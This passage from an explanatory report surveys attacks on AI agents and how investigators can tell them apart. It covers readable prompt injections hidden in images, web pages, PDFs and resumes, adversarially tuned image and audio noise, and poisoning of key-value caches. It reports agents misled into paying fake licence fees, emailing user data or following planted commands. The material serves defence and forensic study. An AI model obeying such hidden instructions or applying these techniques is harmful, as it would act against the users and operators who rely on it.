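Chang and colleagues obtained the 94.2% success rate on Qwen2.5-VL in this more favourable situation, where the attacker had the model's weights, the system prompt and the user's instruction or an approximation of it. They also defined success more loosely, counting an attack as successful whenever the agent's plan was closer to the attacker's goal than to the user's.

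Their study is especially useful because it tested prompt injection and an embedding-level attack in the same kind of agent. The agent receives a picture and an editing request, and writes a plan made up of tool calls. For the prompt injections, Chang and colleagues printed a readable instruction on the picture in one of seven styles. For the embedding-level attacks, they added noise tuned on Qwen2.5-VL in four versions, which gave different priority to effect, invisibility and robustness. The success rates for misleading instructions and goals were as follows:

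| Model running the agent | Visible text | Random noise | Noise tuned on Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | below 6% | 2.7% | 85.1–94.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | – | 1.3% | 3.3–14.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7–28.7% | 0% | 0–1.3% |

The two attacks worked on different models. Qwen2.5-VL almost always ignored the printed instructions but had almost no defence against noise tuned on its own weights. GPT-4o, whose weights are not public, was hardly affected by the noise but sometimes followed the printed instructions. The most effective style of instruction succeeded in 28.7% of cases overall, and in 50.7% when it told the agent to drop the edit and do a different kind of task.

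A model can ignore printed instructions without identifying them as hostile. In a separate test, most of the models could read text on an image more than 80% of the time, but many left it out of their plans. In one comparison, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions, but only 3.7% of the helpful ones, such as copyright notices. Ignoring a real warning sign could be as dangerous for a robot or a car as obeying a fake one.

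To mitigate this, Chang and colleagues propose splitting the agent's work into three model calls. The first call describes any text or symbols in the picture, the second decides whether they are a legitimate constraint or an attempt to mislead, and the third writes the plan accordingly. With GPT-4o, this kept the success rate of misleading text below 6% in all seven styles, and the agent still followed at least 80% of the helpful text.

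The same mitigation was much less effective against tuned noise. On Qwen2.5-VL, 34% to 56% of the noise attacks still succeeded, so Chang and colleagues overstate its effect when they claim it secures models against both kinds of attack. A likely reason is that the second call can check only what the first call put into words, and noise contains no words to report. The first call also has to process the perturbed image, so the noise may distort its description.

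JPEG compression, a simple form of image processing that discards fine detail, worked better, cutting the noise's success rate to between 3% and 8%. Li and colleagues found that compression reduced the success rate of their attention attack on Qwen-VL from 92% to 6%. A website that compresses uploaded images may therefore destroy many perturbations by accident, although an attacker who expects compression can preserve somewhat more of the effect.

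### Perturbed sound

Attackers can tune recordings much as they tune images. Some audio models convert sound into tokens from a fixed set, which blocks direct calculation of the gradient but doesn't reliably prevent attacks. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the gradient across this step and attacked 13 models, including some that use such tokens.

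Chen and colleagues assume a third-party attacker who can alter a recording but doesn't know what the user will say or type about it. This is much more realistic than ASTRA's assumption, which gives the attacker the full prompt. The user's words compete with the recording for the model's attention, so they tuned each recording with many requests and trained it to attract more attention. They also made the changes sound like a room's echo. On requests not used in the tuning, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour, including refusing to help and misusing tools.

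The attack also has features of both mechanisms. Chen and colleagues call it auditory prompt injection, but a listener can't hear the instruction, so the attack counts as embedding-level under the definition used here. The altered sound makes the model write an instruction into its own response, which the model then treats as a request from the user. An investigator might therefore find a readable instruction in the model's output but not in the recording.

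An earlier study, *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025), made subtle changes to harmless recordings such as greetings and questions about the weather. The altered recordings made five models produce harmful content, with average success rates of 60% to 78% on two benchmarks. The attacker again needed the model's weights. The success rates in the two audio studies aren't directly comparable, because this one measured harmful content and the other measured control over an assistant's behaviour.

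### Models with secret weights

Without a model's weights, an attacker can't calculate the gradient directly, so they usually tune the file on an open-weight model and hope it also works on the target. In the simplified example, every colour value moved in the direction that helped the attacker. The directions that help on a different model may be unrelated, in which case the effects of most of the shifts cancel, as they do for random noise. Real models share some features, so the attack sometimes keeps part of its effect.

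Fort measured his law on open models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and his attacks change embeddings that users of a closed model can't reach, so his work offers no evidence about closed models. Chang and colleagues found that noise tuned on Qwen2.5-VL almost completely failed on GPT-4o in the agents they tested. Liu and Lao tried only one image on GPT-4o, the code screenshot that had produced the attacker's web address. GPT-4o mentioned the distortion, read the code correctly and didn't mention the address. Liu and Lao call this result suggestive, and they didn't keep the transcript.

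*Seeing No Evil* reports more transfer, but its figures conflict. The main text gives success rates of 52.0% on GPT-4o, 39.6% on Claude 3.5 and 54.8% on Gemini 1.5, while the appendix gives averages of 17.0%, 29.6% and 34.8%. The appendix averages are easier to trust because they match the per-benchmark results listed with them. They are still well above the 6% to 12% for the earlier image attack, so some of the effect seems to transfer. However, Li and colleagues don't report how often these closed models answered the same requests with an unaltered image. A jailbreak may also transfer more easily than a specific plan, since many different answers count as a success.

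The strongest results against commercial products come from audio. Chen and colleagues used recordings tuned on their own computers to make voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure run searches, download malicious files and email user information without authorisation. The attack assumes access to the model's weights or those of a closely related model, so the experiment did not test what happens when both are secret. Chen and colleagues point out that many providers publish one or the other.

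Anyone assessing a case therefore needs to know whether the weights of the model, or of a closely related one, are public. This may be true even of a commercial product available only through an online service. If no related weights are public, the measured risk from tuned images is lower but uncertain, since the closed models in the image transfer tests all date from 2024. Readable text is the better-documented threat to such models. On GPT-4o, it succeeded in up to 28.7% of cases, compared with at most 1.3% for transferred noise.

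## How attacks enter and persist in the key-value cache

In most of the attacks described so far, the hostile text, image or recording was still in the model's input when the model misbehaved. Some attacks keep working after that input is gone, because the key-value cache still holds numbers the model computed while the input was there.

### What a cached token retains

In a model's first layer, the keys and values for a word do not depend on the words before it. From the second layer on, they also reflect information that attention has added from earlier positions, so every cached entry in those layers can carry traces of earlier text.

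As a simplified example, suppose each position's residual stream is a single number: 1.0 for an image and 0.2 for the word after it. A head in the first layer splits its weight equally between the two and adds 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the word, bringing it to 0.8. Without the image, the head would have put all its weight on the word and added 0.2, for a total of 0.4. If software later deletes the image's entries from the cache, the word's second-layer entries are still the ones computed from 0.8. To replace them with entries computed from 0.4, the software has to run the word through the model again without the image. It doesn't have to rerun text that came before the image.

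Systems keep old entries partly because recomputing them takes time, especially in conversations of tens of thousands of tokens. But the cache takes up a lot of memory, so some systems drop the entries that seem least useful, often those of images, and leave the rest unchanged. Others have the model summarise the conversation and keep only the summary's cache. The retained entries can carry useful traces of the discarded material. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Kontonis and colleagues that recomputing the retained entries from text lowers accuracy on long reasoning tasks.

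### An image that acts after its removal

Dobre and colleagues built on an attack in which the image stays in the conversation. Schlarmann and Hein described it in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026). They tuned images to have no obvious effect until the user raises a particular topic. The user asks about the picture, gets a normal answer and moves on to other things. When the user later asks which stock to buy, the model recommends the one the attacker chose. The attack worked on open-weight models after more than 25 unrelated turns. The attacker needs the model's weights, and the changes to the image stay within a perturbation budget of 8/255.

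Dobre and colleagues masked the image when the trigger question arrived, setting the attention that later tokens gave it to zero. This has the same effect as deleting the image's cache entries. The original attack's success rate fell to 0%, and the model went back to declining to recommend a stock.

Dobre and colleagues then tuned new images for the attacker's answer with the mask already in place, so a change to the pixels could help only by altering what later tokens stored in the cache while the image was still visible. They had first used soft prompts to show that this kind of persistence was possible, and they call the result Persistent Visual Memory Injection. They counted an attack as successful only if the target appeared in the answer to the trigger question and in none of the earlier answers.

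On Qwen3-VL-8B, the new attack succeeded in roughly 80–90% of conversations when the target was a stock or a political party, and in 40–60% when it was a car or a phone. The stock and party tests used photographs of landmarks, while the car and phone tests used everyday photographs, so either the targets or the pictures could explain the gap. The attack succeeded about as often when Dobre and colleagues masked the image right after the model's first answer, so one exchange was enough for the image to influence the rest of the conversation.

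The attack succeeded less often as conversations grew longer, but tuning the images on longer conversations helped. After 100 turns, the attack worked for 85% of the landmark pictures when the images were tuned on longer conversations, and 50% when they were tuned on shorter ones. These figures are based on the best of three attempts per picture. The averages over all attempts were 42% and 23%, which better estimate how well a single tuned image works.

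The attack also worked on Gemma-4-12B, in more than 90% of conversations with up to three unrelated turns and 73% of those with six. In that model, 40 of the 48 layers can attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens, so the influence must have travelled through the other eight layers or passed from one stretch of text to the next.

The attack also survived when a summary replaced the conversation, as long as the system kept the summary's cache. In tests with the stock and party targets, it succeeded in 89% of conversations if the image stayed visible until the model finished the summary, and in 70% if the model saw it only during the first exchange. The target never appeared in the summary's text in these successful cases, because Dobre and colleagues counted any such case as a failure. These figures again use the best of three attempts, and some conversations showed visible damage. The rates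 were 64% and 57% when every unrelated reply also had to be usable and both the summary and the recommendation fully coherent. These results don't apply to systems that feed the summary's text into a fresh session, which Dobre and colleagues did not test.

### Swapping the caches

The evidence that the cache carries the attack comes from an experiment that kept the text of a conversation fixed. Dobre and colleagues generated a conversation with the tuned image, then ran exactly the same text through the model with the clean image. This gave them two caches for the same words. They combined parts of the two caches, masked the image and asked the trigger question. The table gives success rates among cases where the unmodified attack had worked:

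| Cache of the first exchange | Cache of the later turns | Image tuned for masking at the trigger | Image tuned for masking after the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tuned image | From tuned image | 100% | 100% |
| From tuned image | From clean image | 7% | 76% |
| From clean image | From tuned image | 20% | 0% |
| From clean image | From clean image | 0% | 0% |

The words alone never triggered the attack (bottom row). The reverse test paired words from a conversation about the clean image with the cache from the tuned one, and the attack succeeded in 57% and 92% of cases. Where the influence is stored depends on the tuning. An image that the model sees only once has to store its effect in the first exchange, while one that stays visible for longer can spread it across the conversation.

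Dobre and colleagues also looked for a simple pattern in the activations. They took the residual stream h just before the model began its answer to the trigger question, and computed

u = h(tuned image) − h(clean image)

s = u · d

where d is the average of u over other images, scaled to length 1. The score s therefore measures how far the tuned image pushes the model in the direction that such images usually push it. It separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 in conversations of 2,800 to 12,800 tokens.

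This score can't serve as a detector in its present form. Computing u requires a clean copy of the image, which a defender normally doesn't have, and the AUROC doesn't measure how well the score tells attacks from harmless pictures. Dobre and colleagues didn't steer the model along d, so it's unclear whether this direction causes the behaviour or only accompanies it.

### Attacks through caches that users share

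If a service reuses cached entries across users, an attacker may not need to reach the victim's conversation. The safer form of reuse requires the requests to match exactly from the first token. If two requests begin with the same 2,000 tokens, the entries for those tokens are the same, and the second request can use them without risk. An attacker who puts anything in front of the shared text breaks the match.

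Some newer systems reuse a passage's cache entries wherever the passage appears, regardless of the text before it. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this with an ordinary query. The query contains tuned tokens followed by a passage that other people are likely to use, such as a company's FAQ. The service stores the passage's entries, which the model computed with the tuned tokens in context. When another user's request includes the same passage, the service loads those entries and the model gives the answer the attacker chose, even though nothing in that request comes from the attacker.

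Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 94%, which matches the share of answers that changed at all in their main tests. On average, about 90% changed to the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted. Both figures assume that the attacker has the model's weights. When the researchers tuned the tokens on one Llama model and tried them on six other models, 62–97% of answers still changed, but only 9–46% changed to the attacker's answer. A plain written instruction in place of the tuned tokens worked 17.5% of the time, so a readable prompt injection can also work through a reused cache, but far less reliably.

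Services that reuse passages in this way often recompute 10–20% of the entries, because entries from the wrong context make answers less accurate. Partial recomputation weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. On Llama-3.1-8B, 31–49% of attacks still succeeded when half of the reused entries were recomputed. In a separate test, 11.5–13% still succeeded when 80% were recomputed. An attacker who expects partial recomputation can recover some of the lost success rate.

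The attack also works only if the attacker's version of the passage enters the cache before a harmless version does, and another user needs that passage before the system discards it. Zhang and colleagues consider moderately popular material, such as shared documents and code files, the most likely target. They ran their experiments offline rather than on a production service.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, by Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), examines systems that store the cache of earlier reasoning to help with later questions. Using only the chat interface, an attacker guides the model through misleading reasoning to a wrong answer. The system then discards the reasoning but keeps the answer and its cache. On science and programming questions, the attack succeeded in 40–79% of cases when a later user asked the exact question the attacker had prepared for,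 and in 16–46% when the question was related. The three models tested had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

To isolate the effect of the cache, Zhu and colleagues compared the stored entries with entries for the same answer computed without the discarded reasoning. Attacks succeeded more often with the stored entries on every model and dataset. But the answer's text also contains the attacker's target, so the cache is responsible for only part of the effect. A text classifier that examined only the retained answers flagged 1% of them. Zhu and colleagues built the poisoned caches directly for these tests and measured separately whether chat queries could produce suitable ones, so the success rates don't describe a complete attack on a running service.

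### Attacks on the serving system itself

Other cache attacks require access to the machines that run the model or to their memory. An attacker can't carry them out through data that the model reads, such as a web page, email or image, so they are not prompt injections.

*Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan, 2025) describes History Swapping, an attack that replaces part of a conversation's key-value cache with entries from another conversation. The attacker can read and write the cache in storage or as it moves between devices. Ganesh and colleagues asked Qwen 3 models about espresso and swapped in entries about the life of a star. The topic changed in 64 of 324 runs, and only when every layer was overwritten. Their grid of settings implies that 108 runs overwrote every layer, so the success rate in those runs would be about 59%. In some runs, the model kept discussing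 coffee for hundreds of tokens before changing the subject, and in others its output broke down into repetition.

CacheTrap flips individual bits of the cached values to trigger behaviour the attacker has chosen. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) classes it with attacks based on Rowhammer, which repeatedly accesses one row of a memory chip until bits in neighbouring rows flip.

BlockJack alters the table that serving programs such as vLLM use to record which blocks of the cache belong to which request, not the cached values themselves. An attacker who shares the physical machine and can induce a memory fault changes one entry in this table, so that one user's request reads another user's block. Depending on whose entry changes, the attacker either sees information from the victim's conversation or influences the victim's answer.

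Wang and colleagues tested the second case on 248 medical scenarios with faults simulated in software. Depending on the model tested and the model judging the result, 5.2% to 41.1% of the answers recommended less urgent care than the normal answer while still seeming to fit the patient's question. They also demonstrated the attack with real Rowhammer faults. The developers of vLLM and of a related program, Sonar, confirmed the vulnerability and proposed patches that check the table's assignments. Cache integrity checks that examine only the stored keys and values would miss this attack, because the keys and values are correct but belong to someone else.

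### What deleting the input achieves

Removing a hostile image or document fully stops the attack only if the system also recomputes everything after it from clean text. In the cache-swap test, a cache rebuilt with the clean image never produced the attacker's answer. Many ordinary deployments should recompute automatically because they reuse only exact prefixes, so removing an image breaks the match at that point and the model has to process all later text again. The attack can survive deletion in systems that remove entries from a live cache, keep a summary's cache, or reuse cached passages regardless of context.

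The remedies differ because the attacks leave their influence in different places. The table follows from the mechanisms, and researchers have tested only some of these remedies directly:

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What removes the influence |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Memory Injection | An image in the conversation, tuned with the model's weights | Removing the image |
| Persistent Visual Memory Injection | The same | Removing the image and recomputing everything after it |
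| HijackKV | Queries to a service that reuses passages across users | Discarding the shared entries and recomputing the passage in its new context |
| Reused-reasoning poisoning | Queries to a service that stores reasoning caches | Discarding both the stored answer and its cache |
| History Swapping, CacheTrap | Write access to the cache, or a memory fault | Ending the access, then recomputing the cache |
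| BlockJack | A memory fault on a shared machine | Correcting the block table and regenerating affected answers |

Recomputing the cache doesn't help if the remaining text is contaminated. After a prompt injection, the model's replies, its summary or a saved memory may repeat the attacker's instruction or a false claim, and running that text through the model again restores the influence. If users suspect an image but can't tell how a service manages its cache, they can start a new conversation without the image or the earlier replies. This should be enough against Persistent Visual Memory Injection, but not against HijackKV, because the service may load the same poisoned passage into the new conversation.

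## Check what a user could have seen

An investigator should save exactly what the model received before deleting a suspect file or restarting a conversation. They should then start by comparing that input with what a person would have seen in the same page, document or picture. If the model received readable text that never appeared on screen, that text may contain the instruction the model followed.

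The saved input has to come from the application itself. Copying text out of a browser can miss content that the application's extraction software picked up. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, also point out that different programs can disagree about what a PDF displays and what text it contains. The table lists the main places where the two views can differ:

| Where the content is | Comparison that exposes it |
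|---|---|
| White, tiny or nearly transparent text | Extracted text against a screenshot |
| Elements placed off-screen | Extracted text against a screenshot of the full page |
| HTML comments and metadata | Page source against the screenshot, then against the model's input |
| PDF text layer | Extracted text against the rendered pages |
| Invisible Unicode characters | Characters stored against characters displayed |
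| Text that appears when software shrinks an image | The resized copy against the full-size image |
| Tuned pixel values | The altered image against a clean original |

A mismatch doesn't prove an attack. Many web pages contain image descriptions for blind users, and scanned documents often have an invisible text layer that makes them searchable. The investigator still has to read the extra text and decide whether it could explain what the model did.

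### Web pages

Hiding text on web pages is much older than language models. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, describes white-on-white text as an old trick for manipulating search engines that has now appeared in a US court filing. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) lists other methods, such as one-pixel text, almost transparent colours and elements marked as hidden. Attackers also use HTML comments (notes in the page source that browsers don't display) and metadata, which describes the page to other software.

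Comments and metadata also need to be compared with the model's input, because some applications discard them before the model receives the page. An instruction that is in the page source but not in the model's input can't explain the model's behaviour.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a security company's report from July 2026, describes two live campaigns that used several of these techniques. In one, a website posed as the documentation for a Python library and included hidden instructions for agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key. The instructions were in an element placed far to the left of the visible page and in JSON-LD, a metadata format meant for search engines. Human visitors could also see the payment options, so a screenshot would have shown the fee but not the text aimed at agents.

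Zscaler tested the page on an agent that could browse and make payments. The agent had no spending limit, but no real money was involved. It paid when running on 4 of the 26 models tested: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to present the fake site to models as the official one. No model accepted the fake site as official when it also had the real site's content. Without that content, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when given it alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given no other sources.

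The websites were real, but the payments took place in a test, so Zscaler goes too far in describing these results as real-world impact. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects those payments came from earlier attacks.

To find out how common such pages are, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of websites that adds a snapshot of 2–3 billion pages each month. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injections, used Gemini to assess whether each passage fitted the page around it, then checked the results by hand. Most matches from the phrase search alone were harmless, because articles and research papers about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

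The injections that remained included pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and instructions to keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data, and others tried to delete the files of anyone using an AI assistant. Google found little sophistication in the injections and thought many of the people who wrote them were experimenting. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

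Google's April 2026 report doesn't give the number of cases behind this increase. A rise from 100 pages to 132 and one from 100,000 to 132,000 would both be 32%, so the figure doesn't show how likely an agent is to encounter such a page. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a search for known phrases misses injections with unusual wording.

Forcepoint, another security company, found more developed attempts around the same time. According to Help Net Security, one page contained complete instructions for a PayPal transaction, addressed to agents that can make payments. Several sites shared the same templates, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organised tooling.

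### PDFs and other documents

A PDF contains instructions for drawing a page, and the text that software extracts can differ from what a user sees. An attacker can hide text by placing it outside the page boundaries or behind another element, or by drawing it in white, in a tiny font or in a mode that leaves no mark. A font can also display a different letter from the one stored in the file, so even the visible words may not match the extracted ones.

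The most direct check is to render each page as an image, recognise the text in the image and compare it with the text from the application's own extractor. Some applications give their models only the page images or the text recognised from them, so text that doesn't appear on the rendered page can't reach their models.

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) tested two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, on a pair of algebra quizzes that looked identical. One PDF had a sixth problem in its text layer that didn't appear on the page. Both assistants solved it and mentioned in their answers that it wasn't on the visible quiz. They did not follow several other hidden requests. Howard ran each combination only once, so the test gives no failure rate, but it shows that an assistant's answer can reveal a mismatch between the page and the text layer. A user who sees six answers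 to a five-question quiz has good reason to inspect the file.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, looked for hidden text in 196,682 resumes from the recruitment software company hireEZ. They built two detectors. The cheaper one first looks for text that a person would struggle to see, partly by measuring how far the text colour is from the background:

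D = √((R₁ − R₂)² + (G₁ − G₂)² + (B₁ − B₂)²)

R, G and B are the red, green and blue values, each from 0 to 255. Text colored (250, 250, 250) on a white background (255, 255, 255) has a distance of √75, or about 8.7, while black text on white has a distance of about 442. The detector also checks font size and how much visible ink the text leaves on the page. A language model then decides whether each suspicious passage looks like a deliberate attempt to manipulate the screening.

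The other detector gives a vision model both the rendered pages and the extracted text, and asks it which passages appear only in the text. On 62,029 resumes that both detectors could process, Zhang and colleagues checked samples of the results by hand:

| Result | Resumes | Checked by hand | Hidden manipulation confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the cheaper detector flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
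| Only the vision model flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these checks, they estimated that 86.1% of the cheaper detector's flags and 92.7% of the vision model's were correct. False alarms included decorative text, watermark fragments, and visible passages that the vision model wrongly flagged as hidden. The vision model took about 25 seconds and cost 1.3 cents per resume, while the cheaper detector took 1.35 seconds and cost 0.01 cents. Running the cheaper detector on every resume and the full comparison only on those it flags would save money, but it would miss anything that only the vision model can find.

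The cheaper detector flagged 2,030 resumes in the full collection, or about 1%. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, but it includes false alarms. If 86.1% of the flags were correct across the collection, about 1,750 resumes, or 0.9%, would contain real manipulation. The detector may also have missed cases. A check of 100 unflagged resumes found none, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, or about 1,800 missed cases in that group alone. The true rate could be somewhat below 1% or well above it.

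Most of the hidden text contained no instruction. In the collection's two sets of resumes, 90.5% and 95.7% of the flagged cases contained only material such as lists of skills or invented experience. This leaves about 140 resumes with a hidden instruction, or roughly 7 in every 10,000. Duke University's announcement of the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, is therefore misleading in its claim that at least 1% of the resumes contained hidden instructions.

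Hidden qualifications can work better than a hidden order to approve the candidate. *ResumeShield* (2026) notes that many hiring systems sort a resume into fields such as skills and education before scoring it. An invented skill fits into one of these fields, but an instruction may not. Some applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before language models were common in hiring. The share of flagged resumes in the longer-running set stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

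Other companies' figures vary widely. The Independent reports that the staffing company ManpowerGroup found hidden text in about 10% of the resumes it scanned with a new AI system, while the hiring platform Greenhouse put the figure at 1% of applications. The companies may have counted different things or received different kinds of applicants.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian generated 29,322 one-page PDFs and hid instructions in a third of them. A detector that combined the PDF's structure with its extracted text caught 971 of 973 injected test files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 clean ones. Detection from structure alone was much less accurate. If 1% of files contained hidden instructions, the combined detector would raise about four false alarms for every real attack. It could well perform worse on real documents, because the same software produced all the test files.

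### Invisible characters

Text can also contain characters that take up no space on the screen. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines variation selectors, 256 Unicode characters that change the appearance of the character before them. One, for example, turns a plain check mark into a coloured emoji. Variation selectors have no visible effect after an ordinary letter, but copying and pasting preserves them, and the tokenizer still turns them into tokens.

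Counting characters exposes hidden characters. "Hello World" has 11 characters, including the space. If software counts 31 in a line that displays only those words, the line contains 20 characters that a reader can't see. Most variation selectors take four tokens each with GPT-4's tokenizer, so 20 of them would add about 80 tokens. A single variation selector after an emoji is normal, but a long run of them after ordinary letters has no typographic purpose.

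Someone could use the characters to encode ordinary text, and decoding them would then reveal a readable instruction. Gao and colleagues instead searched for sequences that made models answer harmful questions. These sequences encode no message and work through the tokens they produce.

### Images

Software often shrinks an image before the model receives it, which can make unnoticeable text readable. If an application reduces an image of 3,584 × 3,584 pixels to Gemma 3's input size of 896 × 896, each new pixel replaces a block of 16 old ones. Some resizing methods give most of the weight to a few pixels in each block. An attacker who controls those pixels can add letters that look like texture in the large image but are readable in the small one.

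To check for this, an investigator should look at the resized copy that the application sent to the model. Zooming out in an image viewer may not reproduce that copy, because the viewer may use a different resizing method. If the resized copy shows a legible instruction and the model followed it, the case is a prompt injection.

A perturbed image is different because the user can look at everything the model received and still notice nothing. To measure how closely their perturbed images resembled the originals, Li and colleagues used structural similarity, or SSIM. It compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images x and y:

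SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

Here μ is the average brightness, σ² is the variance, which measures contrast, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which measures how closely the two patterns of light and dark match. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the result stable in dark or flat areas. Identical images score 1. Software usually calculates the score in many small windows and averages the results.

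Li and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.998 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, 0.990 at 16/255 and 0.963 at 32/255. They describe the image at 16/255 as visually indistinguishable from the original. But an image with a high average score can have areas that score much lower, as a simplified calculation shows. At 16/255, the typical change to a colour value was about 10 steps. Suppose this change is unrelated to the picture's pattern and leaves the average brightness the same. In a detailed area with a standard deviation of 70, the variance is 4,900 in the original and 5,000 in the altered version, and the covariance is 4,900. With the usual C₂ of 58.5, the score is 9,858.5 / 9,958.5, or 0.990. In a patch of clear sky with a standard deviation of 5, the same noise gives a score of 0.52.

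A careful viewer might therefore notice grain in a smooth background even when the overall score is high. The score also doesn't measure how dangerous an image is. An earlier attack on LLaVA-1.5 had the same SSIM of 0.990 at this budget but succeeded 57.9% of the time, compared with 72.9% for Li and colleagues' attack.

Li and colleagues made the noise visible by subtracting the original image from the altered one and magnifying the difference tenfold. The noise was spread across the whole picture. This method requires the clean original, because a colour value of 136 could be unaltered or could be a 120 that the attacker raised by 16. A user who receives a single picture can ask the sender for the source file or search online for an earlier copy. But resizing and compression can also change values throughout a picture, so a difference between two copies may be harmless.

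### Why "hidden" doesn't identify the attack

Both kinds of attack can be hidden from the user or in plain sight:

| | Readable instruction | No readable instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the user | White text on a web page | A tuned sequence of invisible characters |
| On display | An order printed on a sign | A photograph with tuned pixel values |

Extracting the content is more informative because white text becomes an ordinary sentence in a text file, while the pixel values of a perturbed photograph are still hundreds of thousands of numbers. Hidden text may also be neither kind of attack. For example, a concealed list of skills is readable and dishonest, but it doesn't instruct the model to do anything.

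The field evidence covers only text. Google searched for typical phrases, Zscaler analysed hidden text on websites, and the resume study compared extracted text with rendered pages. These studies document readable injections and hidden data outside research, but no embedding-level attacks. Their methods would not have detected a perturbed image or an altered cache, so the studies aren't evidence that such attacks don't happen. The embedding-level attacks described in the preceding sections all come from research, including the ones that worked on commercial voice agents.

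### What logs keep and lose

A log of the full text sent to the model preserves the most important evidence of a prompt injection, the instruction itself, but usually doesn't show whether the user could have seen it. For example, turning a PDF into plain text discards each passage's position, font and drawing mode, as well as any annotations. The original file is the only reliable record of these details.

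If the log contains only a web address, the page may have changed by the time the investigator opens it, or the site may show browsers and agents different content. Saving the page source and a screenshot at the time of the request avoids this problem. Invisible characters are also easy to lose, because a log viewer may not display them and some software removes them before saving the text.

Text logs are much less useful for images and sound. They may contain only a file name or a reduced copy, and compression can destroy most of a perturbation's effect. A model may therefore behave normally on a compressed copy even if the original was hostile. The application should keep the unchanged original file and the resized version that the model received.

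Attacks through the key-value cache can leave even less evidence, because the same transcript can lead to different answers when the caches differ. To investigate one, the operator also needs a record of which cached entries each request reused and which earlier request created them.

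## Decide which kind of attack a case is

To classify a case, an investigator needs to know what carried the payload into the model and what made it work. It's easy to run the two together, because text usually carries readable instructions and altered images often carry tuned noise. But every combination is possible:

| What carries the payload | Readable meaning does the work | Tuned numerical effect does the work |
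|---|---|---|
| Text | White text in a PDF that gives the model an order | A tuned string of invisible characters that encodes no message |
| Continuous values, such as pixels | Lettering in an image, however faint | A photograph with tuned noise |

The examples in the middle column are prompt injections if the model follows the instruction. Those in the right-hand column are embedding-level attacks. Some attacks belong in both. In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) start with a picture of written words and add a small perturbation that brings the picture's embedding closer to that of the same words as text. The words state the request, and the perturbation is meant to make it more effective. Such mixtures count as prompt injection, as do readable instructions with tuned tokens.

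Four tests help distinguish the two kinds of attack. They are inferred from experiments run for other purposes and are not an established protocol. The investigator should run them on a copy of the system that has the same model and settings but harmless stand-ins for its tools.

The investigator also has to repeat each test, because most attacks work only some of the time. If an attack succeeds with probability p in each run, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.3, the chance of five failures in a row is 17%, and it takes nine runs to bring the chance below 5%. A single normal answer after a change to the input is therefore weak evidence that the change removed the attack.

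### Read a faithful transcript

The investigator writes out every word in the input, including words in images and recordings, and looks for an instruction that matches what the model did. If there is one, prompt injection is the most likely explanation. If there isn't, the cause could be an embedding-level attack or an ordinary mistake by the model.

The model under suspicion is a poor choice for making the transcript. Liu, Xu and colleagues (*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, 2026) planted harmless commands in 191 documents and gave them to six models, either as text or as page images. In one test, they asked Qwen3-VL-8B to copy out a command that told it to replace its answer with a fixed phrase. When the document was text, the model obeyed the command instead of copying it in 89 of 90 cases.

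Separate text-recognition software avoids this problem but can also fail. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) examines small changes to an image that target text-recognition models but leave the image looking the same to a person. A person should therefore enlarge the image, raise its contrast, and check the transcript against it.

An instruction in the transcript may also have had no effect. Liu and colleagues' page images included commands to add a marker or change the format of the answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly copied more than 90% of these commands but carried out only 38% of the marker commands and 58% of the format commands. GPT-5-nano copied just over half and carried out none.

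### Replace the input with its transcript

Next, the investigator replaces the image, recording or file with its transcript, still labelled as untrusted. If the model misbehaves as before, the words alone are enough to cause the behaviour. If the misbehaviour stops, something missing from the transcript, such as tuned noise, may have contributed to it.

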